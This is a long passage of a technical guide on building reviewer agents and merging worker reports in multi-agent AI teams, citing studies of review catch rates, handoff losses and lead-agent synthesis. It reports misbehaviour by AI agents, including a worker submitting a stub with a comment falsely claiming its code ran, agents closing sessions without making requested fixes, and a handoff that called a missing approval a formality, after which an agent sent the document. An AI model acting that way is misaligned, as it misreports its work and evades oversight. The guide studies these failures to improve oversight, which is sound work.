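The new brief is easier to write when the writer already knows what the mistake is. In real use, a lead lists only the assumptions it has identified, and might omit that it counts sales by order date while the user counts them by delivery date. The brief could ask each worker to name one assumption that the lead didn't list. A developer should then test the brief with planted mistakes about dates, duplicates and missing offices as well as currencies.

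## Setting up reviewer agents that do not rubber-stamp

A worker can object only to mistakes it can see from its brief and files, so even well-briefed workers will miss some of the lead's mistakes. A reviewer agent gives the team another chance to catch them, before the workers start or before the user gets the result. A careless reviewer can be worse than none, because its approval gives the lead and the user a reason to stop checking.

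### Why reviewers approve flawed work

A reviewer that gets its brief from the lead can inherit the lead's mistake, as the sales-report reviewer did when it was told to check the figures in dollars. If the reviewer also runs on the same model, a claim that seems plausible to the lead will probably seem plausible to the reviewer too.

A reviewer may also see a summary instead of the work. *CMIP-Forge* (Pantiukhin, Shapkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a worker agent analyses climate data and submits its code to two reviewers. In one session the worker submitted a stub containing only library imports and a comment in which the worker claimed that the code had produced its charts successfully. Both reviewers rejected it, but a reviewer that trusted the comment would have approved the analysis without seeing it.

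The wording of the request matters too, because a reviewer that is asked only whether a plan is sound can answer in one word without reasoning about it. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests language models as reviewers of hardware designs, found that asking for the reasoning before the verdict improved results more than any other change.

A harness can also make approval easier than rejection, because an approval ends the job while a rejection starts another round of work. In four of CMIP-Forge's seven case studies, the worker acknowledged a reviewer's request for a code change but closed the session without resubmitting the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which may record a rejection while the work goes ahead, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what can happen next.

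People rubber-stamp too. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that developers approve agent-written code because it looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort. He proposes that an independent agent review routine changes and that people step in only when the agent is unsure or the risk is high. However, this is a position paper with no new data, and he concedes that a reviewer from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code may share its blind spots.

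### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose a lead writes 100 plans, of which 10 are flawed. A reviewer catches 40% of the flawed plans and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones. It approves 6 flawed plans and 85.5 sound ones, so about 1 in 15 approved plans is flawed.

A reviewer's approval rate is almost useless for judging how well it catches flawed plans. Of the 100 plans here, 10 are flawed, so a perfect reviewer would approve 90, and this one approves 91.5. A reviewer that rejected 8.5% of plans at random would also approve 91.5 on average, including about 9 of the 10 flawed ones.

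In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed how a second opinion changes such figures by comparing two ways for an organisation to choose projects. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, it goes ahead if any one of several units does. If each reviewer independently approves a plan with probability p, a two-level hierarchy approves it with probability p² and a two-unit polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − p)². In the example, p is 0.6 for a flawed plan and 0.95 for a sound one.

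| Approval rule | Flawed plans approved, of 10 | Sound plans approved, of 90 | Flawed share of approvals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 6.0 | 85.5 | 6.6% |
| Two independent reviewers, both must approve | 3.6 | 81.2 | 4.2% |
| Two independent reviewers, one approval is enough | 8.4 | 89.8 | 8.6% |
| Two identical reviewers, either rule | 6.0 | 85.5 | 6.6% |

Requiring a second independent approval stops 2.4 more flawed plans and blocks about 4.3 more sound ones. The second approval is worthwhile if letting a flawed plan through does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as blocking a sound one. An identical reviewer doubles the review work without changing any decisions, and a second approver that almost never overrules the first isn't much better.

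In Sah and Stiglitz's model a rejected project is lost, but a lead agent can revise a rejected plan and submit it again. A wrong rejection therefore does less harm, which favours requiring both approvals. But the lead could also resubmit the same flawed plan to a fresh reviewer each time. The plan would then have a 60% chance of approval on the first attempt, 84% within two and 94% within three, and the team would unintentionally become a polyarchy. The harness can prevent this by attaching every earlier rejection to the new submission.

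### What reviewers catch when someone plants the faults

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., OpenAI, 2024) found that models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than OpenAI's paid contractors did, but also reported some that did not exist. Those critics were based on GPT-4, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested newer models as reviewers on 30 pieces of work (Python modules, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. According to Song's run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 30. The reviewers listed every fault they could find, and a program matched their findings to the planted errors.

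| Reviewer | What it saw | Planted errors it found | Findings that matched a planted error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6, same session | The whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Opus 4.6, new session | The work only | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | The work and the request | 20.0% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The work and the request | 24.9% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | The work and the request | 38.4% | 28.6% |
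| GPT-5.4 | The work only | 39.8% | 27.5% |

The 40% in the example is therefore at the top of the measured range, at least for a plan with a single fault. A plan with several faults is easier to reject, since finding one is enough. The last column probably overstates false alarms, because it counts a genuine fault that nobody planted as one.

The reviewers were better at finding errors than omissions. GPT-5.4 found 58% of the factual errors but only 21% of the missing functions, and Opus 4.6 in a new session found 48% and 19%. This suggests that reviewers would often miss mistakes like the one in the sales report, which began when a summary left something out.

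### Does the second reviewer need a different model?

Song's data also show that a second review helped more when it came from a different model. In the first run, a new-session Opus review found 56 of the 150 errors and a GPT-5.4 review of the same material found 64. Together they found 85 (56.7%), while two Opus reviews together found only 64 (42.7%). If the Opus and GPT-5.4 reviewers had missed errors independently, as the approval arithmetic assumes, they would have found about 96.

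GPT-5.4 may be the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces of work where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a gap that could easily be chance. The matching program may also have undercounted the errors Opus found, because it compared keywords with Korean descriptions of the errors and 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in that run were in English. Song's evidence suggests that a different model helps, but a developer shouldn't rely on the exact gain.

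Larger studies also suggest that models make many of the same errors. As Song reports, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Errors were more highly correlated among larger and more accurate models, so two of the best models may be less independent than one would expect from models made by different companies.

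Adding more reviewers doesn't solve the problem of rubber-stamping. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security flaw, even though some of them were assigned to attack the claim. A single test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

#### Models judging their own work

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that language models tend to favour text they wrote themselves. Starting a new session is the usual remedy, but it made no significant difference in Song's experiment. Opus 4.6 scored 27.1 when it reviewed its own work in the same session and 28.6 in a new one, on a scale of 0 to 100 that combines the two percentages in the table. When asked for a second pass in the same session, it scored significantly lower, at 21.7.

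*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared self-review with review by another model on 116 programming problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote a program for every problem, then reviewed both sets of programs. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return a final program whether or not it had found a fault.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing programs repaired | Working programs broken | Pass rate before and after |
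| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% → 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% → 84.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% → 91.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% → 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 repaired almost two thirds of its own failing programs, so a model can catch its own mistakes. But Opus 4.7 gained nothing from reviewing itself. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Opus had already checked its work more thoroughly the first time, which fits its longer time per problem (86 seconds, against 39 for GPT-5.5).

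Using a different model as the reviewer helped when one model reviewed the other's work and did harm when the roles were swapped. The test covered only one pair of models, and ten failing Opus programs are too few for a reliable repair rate. Still, the result suggests choosing a reviewer at least as capable as the author before considering which company made the reviewer.

### A plan needs sources and code needs tests

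A code reviewer can run the program, which settles many questions that reading can't. For example, in one problem from *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), a benchmark of patches by coding agents, a database lookup should accept only the values True and False. The agent adds a guard that rejects anything not in the list (True, False), along with a test of its own. The patch looks right, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the guard lets 1 through. To decide whether a patch is correct, the benchmark removes any tests the agent wrote and runs the project's official ones, since the agent's tests can share its misunderstanding.

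Reports can contain checkable claims too. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) tested ways of checking research claims against recorded evidence, using 504 packets with 553 planted faults. A program that applied fixed checks caught all 553. A language model given the same evidence caught 61.8%, and one that could also use a calculator caught 57.7%. The program was nine to ten times faster and raised no false alarms on the originals. But the program can find only faults that someone has written a check for, so it may miss real faults despite its perfect score on planted ones.

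The models' verdicts also varied between runs. Over five runs, the model without a calculator gave the same verdict every time on 396 of the 504 packets, and the one with a calculator did so on only 259. These results contradict Monperrus's description of agent reviews as deterministic.

A plan usually can't be run, so a false premise such as "All amounts are in US dollars" triggers no error, and every later step can follow from it correctly. The plan reviewer should therefore trace each premise to its source. It needs access to the files and to the user's first message, taken from the harness's stored copy, and it should list each premise beside the passage that supports it. In the sales report, the reviewer would find no passage that supports "dollars" and a remark in the user's message that contradicts it. The planted-fault studies above tested finished work, so a reviewer's catch rate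 on plans could well be lower.

Some plan faults become testable once work starts. If last quarter's sales were about 4 million dollars, a program can flag a total of 153 million, but it wouldn't catch the plausible 4 million that results from worker 3's unreported conversion.

### Checking that a review took place

A developer has to know that a review took place before judging whether it was any good. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, built a system in which one company's coding agent answers a question and another company's agent reviews the answer. The review is advisory and arrives after the user has the answer. In October 2026 they reported a pilot of 20 paired turns, each with one instruction, the answer and the review. The tasks involved reading and analysing a real codebase.

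In 8 of the 20 turns, the reviewer raised at least one point that would have substantively improved the answer. With so few turns, the true rate could be anywhere from 19% to 64%. Claude found such a point in 2 of 10 answers by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Codex found one in 6 of 10 answers by Claude. These results don't show which reviewer was better, because the two reviewed answers to different tasks and a single Claude Opus 5 agent judged all 20 reviews. The reviewers' catch rate is also unknown, because nobody established how many faults they missed.

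Xu and Chen also tested the reviewing software itself, mostly by creating faults around simulated reviewers. This work is more useful to a developer than the pilot, and it documents three cases in which the software recorded an invalid review as complete. In the first, the reviewer had received only part of the material. Xu and Chen reproduced this with a 300,000-character text, delivering 1%, 50%, 99% or all but one character of it. Each time, a simulated reviewer returned a clean verdict and the old software counted it. In the second, they cancelled a simulated review while its process was shutting down, and the software still recorded it as complete. In the third, the reviewer's process failed after writing a properly formatted verdict.

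Xu and Chen found the third fault only after they had begun a follow-up study. They hadn't recorded whether each reviewer process had ended normally, so they couldn't tell whether the fault had affected any of their 25 completed observations. They set all 25 aside and started over.

A harness that treats a failed review as "no problems found" rubber-stamps plans even if the reviewer is excellent. A failed review should count as missing, and the plan should wait for another one. The harness therefore has to record, for every review, whether the reviewer received the full material, whether the process ended normally, and which model did the review.

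### MASRubric's audit gate

*MASRubric* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) places an auditor between the agents to check each message before other agents can read it. GPT-5.4 first reads runs in which a team got the wrong answer, then writes criteria that describe the errors. Each criterion gives the misconception, the situations in which it arises and a check that would expose it.

While the team works, the auditor retrieves the criteria that fit a message, at most five for mathematics and three for code, and judges them one at a time. The message passes if it satisfies at least 60% of them for mathematics or all of them for code. Otherwise the auditor returns it to its author with the reasons, up to three times, and withholds it if it still falls short.

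On nine sets of mathematics problems, the gate raised average accuracy from 51.2% to 52.7% in a team with a fixed structure and from 50.9% to 53.7% in a team where a selector chose the next agent. On four sets of programming problems, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 48.4%. Some of the sets are tiny, and in a set of 30, one question changes the score by more than 3 points. The gains are modest given that, in the team with a selector, the gate used 2.63 times as many tokens on the mathematics problems.

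On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, 94.2% of messages passed the first audit and the team answered 91.7% of the problems correctly. On the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, only 52.7% of messages passed the first audit. After revisions, all but 6.3% had passed, but the team answered only 17% of the problems correctly, compared with 16% without auditing. Several messages contribute to each answer and many of them may be sound, but the auditor probably approved a lot of wrong work. It ran on the same 8-billion-parameter model as the agents it audited.

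The 60% threshold is also risky for wrong premises. A message that satisfies three criteria out of five passes, even if violating one of the other two is fatal. A developer could let some criteria block a message on their own. After a failed sales report, for example, one such criterion might require that whenever a total combines several countries, each amount has a currency taken from its source. Only a few criteria should be able to block a message alone, because Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that a strict threshold for mathematics lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, which they attribute to the auditor's occasional overeager objections.

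### When the reviewer is wrong

A review that can change the work can also damage it. In the test by Xiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 broke 13 of the 106 working programs that Opus 4.7 had written. In one program, it replaced a correct method for finding a moving median with a solution built on a different data structure, and the new version failed the hidden tests.

Whether review helps depends on the share of drafts that are faulty. When GPT-5.5 reviewed programs by Opus, it repaired 30% of the failing ones and broke about 12% of the working ones. At those rates, review improves the pass rate only if more than about 29% of the drafts are faulty, and only 8.6% were. When Opus reviewed GPT-5.5, the threshold was about 7%, and 28% of the drafts were faulty. As the models writing the drafts improve, a reviewer that always rewrites has fewer faults to fix and more working code to break. Xiang and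 colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to decide first whether to intervene.

A worker that trusts its reviewers too much can also cause damage. Pantiukhin and colleagues found that CMIP-Forge's reviewers sometimes invented plausible physical constraints. When both reviewers made the same false criticism, the worker deferred to them and introduced errors into correct code, even though its instructions told it to reject criticism that contradicted the statistics from its own runs. The reviewers came from different model families, Claude and GPT, but this did not always stop them from making the same mistake.

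A review also improved an analysis of El Niño by leading the worker to replace a measure that unfairly penalised climate models whose natural cycles were out of step with the real ones. Removing the reviewers would have lost this correction. Pantiukhin and colleagues instead propose that reviewers supply verifiable evidence and that a separate arbiter settle disputes by running small experiments. This would stop the worker from siding with whoever sounds more authoritative.

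In *ExecuGraph*, Deekshith, Prabha and colleagues (2026) removed the reviewer's veto from their coding system after a confident but mistaken reviewer blocked correct code during early development. The reviewer now lists possible failures as advice, and the system accepts or rejects code based only on the result of running it. When an optimiser later rewrites a working program, the system tests the new version and keeps the old one if the new one fails.

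This protection depends on the tests. When ExecuGraph has no prepared tests for a problem, it asks a language model to write some. If that fails, the only check left is whether the code runs without an error. That check would miss a program that adds yen to dollars in the sales report, because the program would still run.

Reviewers can also be too strict. *RTLReviewBench* found that language models rarely missed bugs in hardware designs but often rejected correct ones. Song's reviewers did almost the opposite, missing most of the planted errors. A developer therefore can't assume that a given reviewer will be too strict or too lenient. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) offers a way to test how a worker responds to mistaken criticism, by falsely blaming an agent for a fault and recording whether it accepts the blame, whether it follows the evidence and whether it then damages the work.

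### A procedure for setting up a reviewer

1. **Build a test set before using the reviewer.** Collect 50 plans that are known to be sound, and make a copy of each with one planted fault. Include wrong premises and omitted constraints as well as obvious errors. Add real failures from past runs, because *RTLReviewBench* found that artificial faults hid some of the bugs that reviewers missed. A random sample of everyday work isn't enough. In Jarmak's example, 100 routine items contain 2 defects, so one miss changes the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points. Even with 50 planted faults, a measured catch rate of 40% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 55%.

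2. **Run every executable check first.** Tests, recomputed sums and comparisons with source files should run before the reviewer starts, and a failed check should block the work by itself. The reviewer can then concentrate on premises and omissions, which programs handle badly. Use tests that the author of the work didn't write.

3. **Give the reviewer the full material.** For a plan, this means the plan itself, the user's original request and the source files, all supplied by the harness. Leave out the lead's argument for the plan, since it invites agreement. In Song's experiment, withholding the request made no real difference to GPT-5.4, but a reviewer looking for a wrong premise has to know what the user said. The harness should confirm that everything arrived before it accepts a verdict.

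4. **Use a separate model that has earned the place.** Run the author's model and at least one other on the test set. Choose a reviewer that is at least as capable as the author, and add a second only if the two together catch clearly more than the better one alone. Don't use agreement between reviewers as a measure of quality. As Jarmak points out, two graders that pass everything agree 100% of the time.

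5. **Ask for reasons first and limit what a rejection can do.** The reviewer should set out what it checked, then approve, reject with evidence, or say that it can't tell. As with a lead's orders to revise, a rejection should stop the work only if a failed check or a quotation from a source backs it. A mere opinion should go to the author as advice, or to the user if a mistake would be costly.

6. **Watch for suspicious approval rates.** If about 10% of plans are flawed, a reviewer that approves 99% of them catches at most 1 flawed plan in 10, even if every rejection is correct. At 97% the limit is 3 in 10, and at 95% it is half. The reviewer in the arithmetic above would approve 50 plans in a row only about 1% of the time, so such a streak is a good reason to run the test set again. A low rate is a warning too. If a reviewer approves only 80% of these plans, it is rejecting at least 10 of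 the 90 sound ones. A rate near 90% proves nothing by itself, because a reviewer that rejects plans at random can produce it as well. On the test set, where half of the plans are flawed, a good reviewer should approve about half, and the one in the example would approve 77 or 78 out of 100.

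## Combining worker reports without dropping what matters

A worker's correct finding helps the user only if the combined report includes it. In the sales report, worker 4's refund file proves that the lead is wrong about the dollars, but that proof may never reach the user, even if no agent decides to hide it.

### Four ways to lose a finding

The worker may leave the finding out. Worker 4's brief asks for the ten largest refunds, so a report listing only those ten is complete. In the subagent design that *Context Cartography* (2026) examines, workers automatically filter and condense what they return, and the user cannot adjust how much they cut. A worker's doubts can also be lost. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that still have several plausible answers but must hand over only one, which the next agent then treats as settled.

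Short worker reports help keep the lead's context window from getting too full, but they carry less information. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models this trade-off for an agent that takes over a job partway through, measuring each loss as the negative logarithm of the chance of success. The attention tax is the loss from having more text in the window. The handoff tax is the loss from starting with a summary, after allowing for the attention tax that the summary saves. In an invented example, an agent succeeds 80% of the time with a summary and 85% with the full material, which are losses of about 0.22 and 0.16. If the extra length of the full material adds 0.05 to its loss, the handoff tax is the 0.06 difference plus 0.05, or 0.11. With that handoff tax, the summary would be the better choice only if the extra length added more than 0.11. A developer would have to measure both taxes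 for their own system.

A worker may report a finding that conflicts with the plan. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated office tasks in which a reviewer had correctly found a reason to stop, such as missing approval to send a document outside the company. A second agent wrote a handoff based on the review, and a third read the handoff and chose an action. Of the handoffs that put a plan or deadline ahead of the problem, 65% weakened or dropped the reason to stop. In one example, the handoff mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality, and the third agent sent the document.

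Finally, the lead may keep a worker's claim but drop its caveat. For example, it might report the ten largest refunds and omit worker 4's remark that the amounts are in three currencies. The list would be wrong as well as incomplete, because a refund of 45,000 yen (300 dollars) would rank above one of 10,000 dollars.

### Short reports keep facts and drop their conditions

For *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 scenarios from fields such as scheduling, medical administration and customer support. Each scenario contained facts that the next agent needed and conditions on sensitive information, such as "for the coordinator only" or "not confirmed". A language model scored each item after the handoff from 0 (absent) to 1 (preserved).

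In ordinary handoffs, the conditions scored 0.88 to 0.95 on average, depending on the model. A 25-word limit lowered this to between 0.56 and 0.69, while the facts stayed at 0.97 or above. Between 25% and 39% of the conditions disappeared completely, but no facts did. Few workers face such a tight limit, but even at 40 words the conditions scored only 0.71 with the weakest of the three models. Relabelling the conditions from "context" to "instructions" changed their scores by at most about 0.07, in either direction, so a lead can't rely on emphasis to preserve them. Most of the conditions concerned privacy, so the results apply to caveats about evidence only by analogy.

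Keeping a fixed set of fields in each report seems to help. When Sun and colleagues compressed the reviewer's finding over several simulated stages, 97.2% of the handoffs weakened the reason to stop, and the next agent took a forbidden action 31.9% of the time. When the compression kept a fixed set of fields, 27.8% of the handoffs weakened the reason to stop, and no agent took a forbidden action. The researchers produced all the stages in a single model response, so a real chain of agents might do better or worse.

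The researchers also repaired 64 damaged handoffs by inserting four fields: the instruction to stop, the unmet condition, who can resolve it, and a safe alternative. The share of runs in which the next agent recognised the block rose from 6.2% to 99.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. The instruction to stop mattered most. Without it, recognition reached only 40.6%, but it stayed above 90% when any other single field was missing. The researchers filled in the fields correctly themselves, so this is good evidence that agents act on clear fields but little evidence about whether workers would write them.

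### RI-Bench: leads that read every report

Compression can't explain every loss, because leads also drop findings from reports they have read in full. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the RI-Bench benchmark to test the synthesis step by itself. They wrote or adapted the subordinates' material in advance, changed one aspect at a time, and measured how the lead's output changed.

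The benchmark has three settings. Two chairs decide whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, a judge rules on a US Supreme Court case, and the chair of a UK parliamentary committee reports on evidence from witnesses. The leads ran on eight models: Claude Opus 5, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5.3 and its Flash version, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. One prompt gave only the role and the task, and another added a list of the role's duties. Xie and colleagues ran 12,392 episodes, of which 6,632 were in the conference setting, 3,840 in court and 1,920 in parliament.

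| Setting | Failure measured | Range across models, plain prompt | All models, plain prompt | All models, duties listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conference | Chair follows a majority of generic reviews against the paper's real outcome | 20% to 71% | 48% | 28% |
| Court | Ruling repeats a planted false fact | 0% to 7% | 3% | 3% |
| Parliament | Report cites a claim without either of its two limitations | 20% to 65% | 47% | 33% |

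The material was in files, and in the median episode the lead agent opened all of them. Most of these failures therefore happened after it had seen the relevant text.

#### Counting reviews instead of weighing them

The conference test used 118 real submissions, 58 accepted and 60 rejected. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote four reviews for each version of the test. In the version relevant here, three generic reviews argued against the paper's real outcome, and one review with specific points about the paper argued for that outcome. An area chair read everything and made a recommendation. A program chair then read the same material and the recommendation, and made the decision.

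Under the plain prompt, the final decision followed the generic majority 48% of the time. Models that saw only the paper also disagreed with the real outcome 31% of the time, so the reviews account for about 17 percentage points of the 48%. Opus 5's average rate was 20% with or without the reviews, but GLM-5.3's rose from 25% to 71% with them.

Removing the numerical scores from the reviews barely changed the result, so the chairs were responding to the text. They did notice quality, siding with two specific reviews over two generic ones more often than the paper alone would explain. But in a smaller test with 30 papers and four models, chairs followed the generic side 28% of the time when it outnumbered the specific review two to one, 53% at three to one, and 62% at four to one.

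A lead that follows the majority isn't necessarily wrong, and the paper's real outcome doesn't prove its quality. In a pilot with four papers, two human experts rated the lone reviewer's points accurate more often than those of one generic reviewer. But one expert judged the majority side better grounded on all four papers, and the other did on three. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the number of reviewers on a side influences the lead than that the lead should have sided with the lone reviewer.

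The program chair could correct the area chair, but it agreed with the area chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. Some agreement is expected because both agents read the same papers and reviews. But even when the program chair was prompted to override recommendations that merely counted votes, it agreed in 891 of 939 cases. Adding a second lead above the first, working from the same material, takes more computation and corrects very little.

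#### Checking a fact against the record

In the court setting, the researchers planted one false procedural claim, usually about what the lower court had decided, in the argument of one side's lawyers. The case record given to the judge had the correct version. Only 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%) repeated the false claim as true.

This is encouraging for checkable claims, but the models may have remembered these cases from training. The task also told the judge to begin by stating what the lower court had held, which directed it to the fact the researchers had usually changed. A lead agent merging sales figures gets no similar instruction to check the currency.

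Under the plain prompt, 86% of the rulings gave the correct fact without mentioning that a lawyer had got it wrong, and only 9% pointed out the error. Listing the judge's duties raised the share that pointed it out to 25%. In an agent team, silently correcting a worker's mistake fixes the sentence but gives no warning that the worker's other figures may be wrong for the same reason. Worker 3 made the same kind of silent change when it converted its yen.

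#### Passing on the limits of a claim

For the parliamentary setting, the researchers took one important claim from each of two witnesses in 120 inquiries and rewrote it to include two limitations, such as a small sample or a restriction to one region. A witness might say that waiting times fell by a fifth in a survey of 40 clinics, all in Wales. The report failed if it repeated the fall but mentioned neither the 40 clinics nor Wales. Keeping one of the two was enough to pass, so the failure rate understates how much detail the reports lost.

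Under the plain prompt, the reports cited 877 of the 1,920 claims and dropped both limitations from 410 of them, or 47%. When the prompt listed the duties, they cited 1,054 claims and dropped both from 33%. Among the 723 claims cited under both prompts, the rate also fell from 46% to 33%, so the improvement isn't only due to a change in which claims the reports cited. The second prompt restored limitations on 139 of those claims but removed them from another 51. Qwen did not improve, with a rate of 60% under the plain prompt and 61% under the second.

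The harness may also matter. On the 20 hardest inquiries, with the duties listed, DeepSeek kept at least one limitation on 27% of its cited claims in the researchers' usual harness and on 69% in DeepSeek's own. The two runs cited only 26 and 32 claims, but the gap is large enough to justify repeating the test whenever a developer changes the harness.

#### What the duties prompt costs, and how far to trust the figures

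Listing the chairs' duties made them more independent, even when the majority had the better arguments. In another version of the conference test, three specific reviews agreed with the paper's real outcome and one generic review disagreed. The chairs followed the majority 99% of the time under the plain prompt and 91% with the duties listed. Because a lead told to think for itself will sometimes overrule a well-supported majority, the instruction works best alongside a demand for evidence.

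General ability was a poor guide to performance. GLM-5.3 ranked third of the eight models on a general capability index but last on the average of the three tests under the plain prompt. Opus 5, however, came first on both.

The absolute rates for lost limitations are uncertain. Three people labelled a sample of the same reports, and their estimates of the share of cited claims that had lost both limitations ranged from 14% to 85%. Their majority view and the automatic scorer both gave 47%. The person who found 14% had departed from the written guideline, and that person's labels showed no benefit from listing the duties. The figures are better for comparing models than for predicting how many caveats a particular lead will drop.

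The reports were also fixed in advance, so the lead couldn't ask a worker what it meant, and no worker could object to how the lead summarized its report. Xie and colleagues didn't run a matched test without a hierarchy. A single agent that had gathered the same evidence might drop just as many limitations, so RI-Bench measures how well leads do their job but doesn't show that having a lead causes the failures.

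### A fact in one branch can vanish at the merge

Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) test the merge most directly in *AGENTCOLLABBENCH*. They put a tracer, a unique label attached to an important fact, into one agent's instructions and checked how far it travelled through the team. One tracer, DATA-POLICY-RTN97DAYS-PII500MS, stood for a rule about keeping raw data for 97 days and disguising personal details. The survival score is the depth the tracer reached divided by the depth of the team, averaged over 45 tasks for each team structure.

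The useful comparison is between a chain and a converging structure, in which one agent combines the outputs of several branches, much as a lead combines workers' reports.

| Model | Survival score, chain | Survival score, converging | Handoffs that dropped the tracer, chain | Handoffs that dropped the tracer, converging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 76% | 49% | 16% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 84% | 64% | 8% | 27% |
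| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 97% | 82% | 3% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 21% | 40% | 65% |

Every model did worse when branches converged. Mazumder and colleagues then read the traces of all 90 converging runs that lost the tracer. In 47, the merging agent received the tracer in at least one message but left it out of its output. In 22, the tracer was lost before the merge, almost always because the agent that received it never passed it on. In the remaining 21, the merging agent kept the tracer but a later agent dropped it.

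Prominently labeling information didn't guarantee that it would be kept. In one run, an agent marked a rule about approved software images as a "Critical Security Constraint". The merging agent then wrote an otherwise complete deployment file, including the number of copies and the memory limits, but left the rule out. The file would have looked finished to anyone who hadn't read the incoming message.

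These results come from four small models, and stronger ones may lose less. The chains and the converging teams also did different work, because the researchers designed each task for its own structure. The program searched for the exact label, so it would count a loss even if an agent kept the 97-day rule and dropped only its name. In the two examples the researchers describe in detail, the agents lost both the rule and the label.

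In teams where every agent could message every other, tracer survival was 100% for all four models because the tracer didn't have to pass through an intermediary. A team with a lead can get part of this benefit without the extra messages if whoever writes the final answer can open the workers' original material.

### When the evidence is spread across workers

Sometimes the decisive finding emerges only when the reports are combined. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Suppose four agents must choose between candidates A and B for a job. All four know the same three strengths of A, and each knows one different strength of B. Each agent therefore prefers A, although together they know of four strengths of B and only three of A.

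In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents discussed and then voted on choices like this about hiring, investment and buying property, in 400 episodes per model. In groups running on Claude Mythos 5, a majority chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so in only 17% to 36% of episodes, worse than a coin toss between the two options. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

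These were groups of peers without a lead, so the result doesn't measure how well leads merge reports, but it suggests that a lead should ask workers for their facts and not only their recommendations. With only recommendations, the lead in the example receives four votes for A and has no reason to doubt them. With the workers' facts, it is in nearly the same position as the single agent that had all the facts. The lead would still have to weigh the facts instead of counting votes, which many leads in RI-Bench failed to do.

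A lead also can't trust a report just because it is unusual. In another of Anthropic's tests, one agent made decisions from the reports of four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Because the reports overlapped, the agent could catch the liar when its reports contradicted the others. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy held near 85% with Mythos 5 but fell to 62% with the Sonnet models. Asking workers to overlap on a few important facts therefore has some value, even though it duplicates work.

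### What a worker should send back

A report format set in advance limits which findings a worker can report. In an example brief from UT Austin course slides, a worker looking for a fault must return the cause, the file and line that prove it, and one minimal fix, and must stop after finding one cause that a test could disprove. This format is short and easy to check, but it has no place for a second fault or for evidence that the task itself rests on a mistake.

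*HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), a framework for dividing research jobs, uses a more open format in which each result contains a summary, a label of resolved or unresolved, and references to the evidence. If the agent runs out of time, it also returns the outstanding gaps. Adding a field for the limits of the answer and another for surprises would cover the losses described above. A surprise is anything that contradicts the brief or that the lead would probably not expect. Workers should write "none" when they have nothing to report in a field, so that a program can reject any report in which the field is missing.

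Limits work better as instructions than as hints. In tests by Wang, Goyal and colleagues, an agent received sensitive information with a condition attached, then wrote for an audience that shouldn't see that information. GPT-5-mini disclosed it in 35 of 48 cases when the condition was "use discretion", in 6 when the handoff asked it to consider not disclosing, and in 2 when the handoff stated that the information was confidential. Worker 4 should therefore write "Do not rank or add these amounts until they are in one currency" instead of "currencies may vary", which the lead could easily ignore.

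A field helps only if its contents are correct. When the same researchers attached a correct list of permitted readers to every fact, GPT-5-mini leaked nothing in 48 cases. When they reversed the lists, it leaked in 44, about as often as with no condition attached. A worker that writes "Limits: none" out of habit could cause similar harm, because the lead would assume the result has no limits. A developer should compare a sample of these fields with the source files.

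The full material should stay in a file that the lead and the reviewers can open, as Anthropic suggests for its Research system. Files alone don't prevent losses, since the leads in RI-Bench opened their files and still lost information. More text isn't always safer either. When GPT-5-mini had direct access to the full transcript, including the conditions, there were 20 leaks in 48 cases, compared with 2 when a handoff stated the condition explicitly. A file is mainly useful because someone can still recover a detail after the lead has dropped it. The best arrangement is probably a short report containing the required fields, with the full file available for reference.

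### A list in which every finding gets an answer

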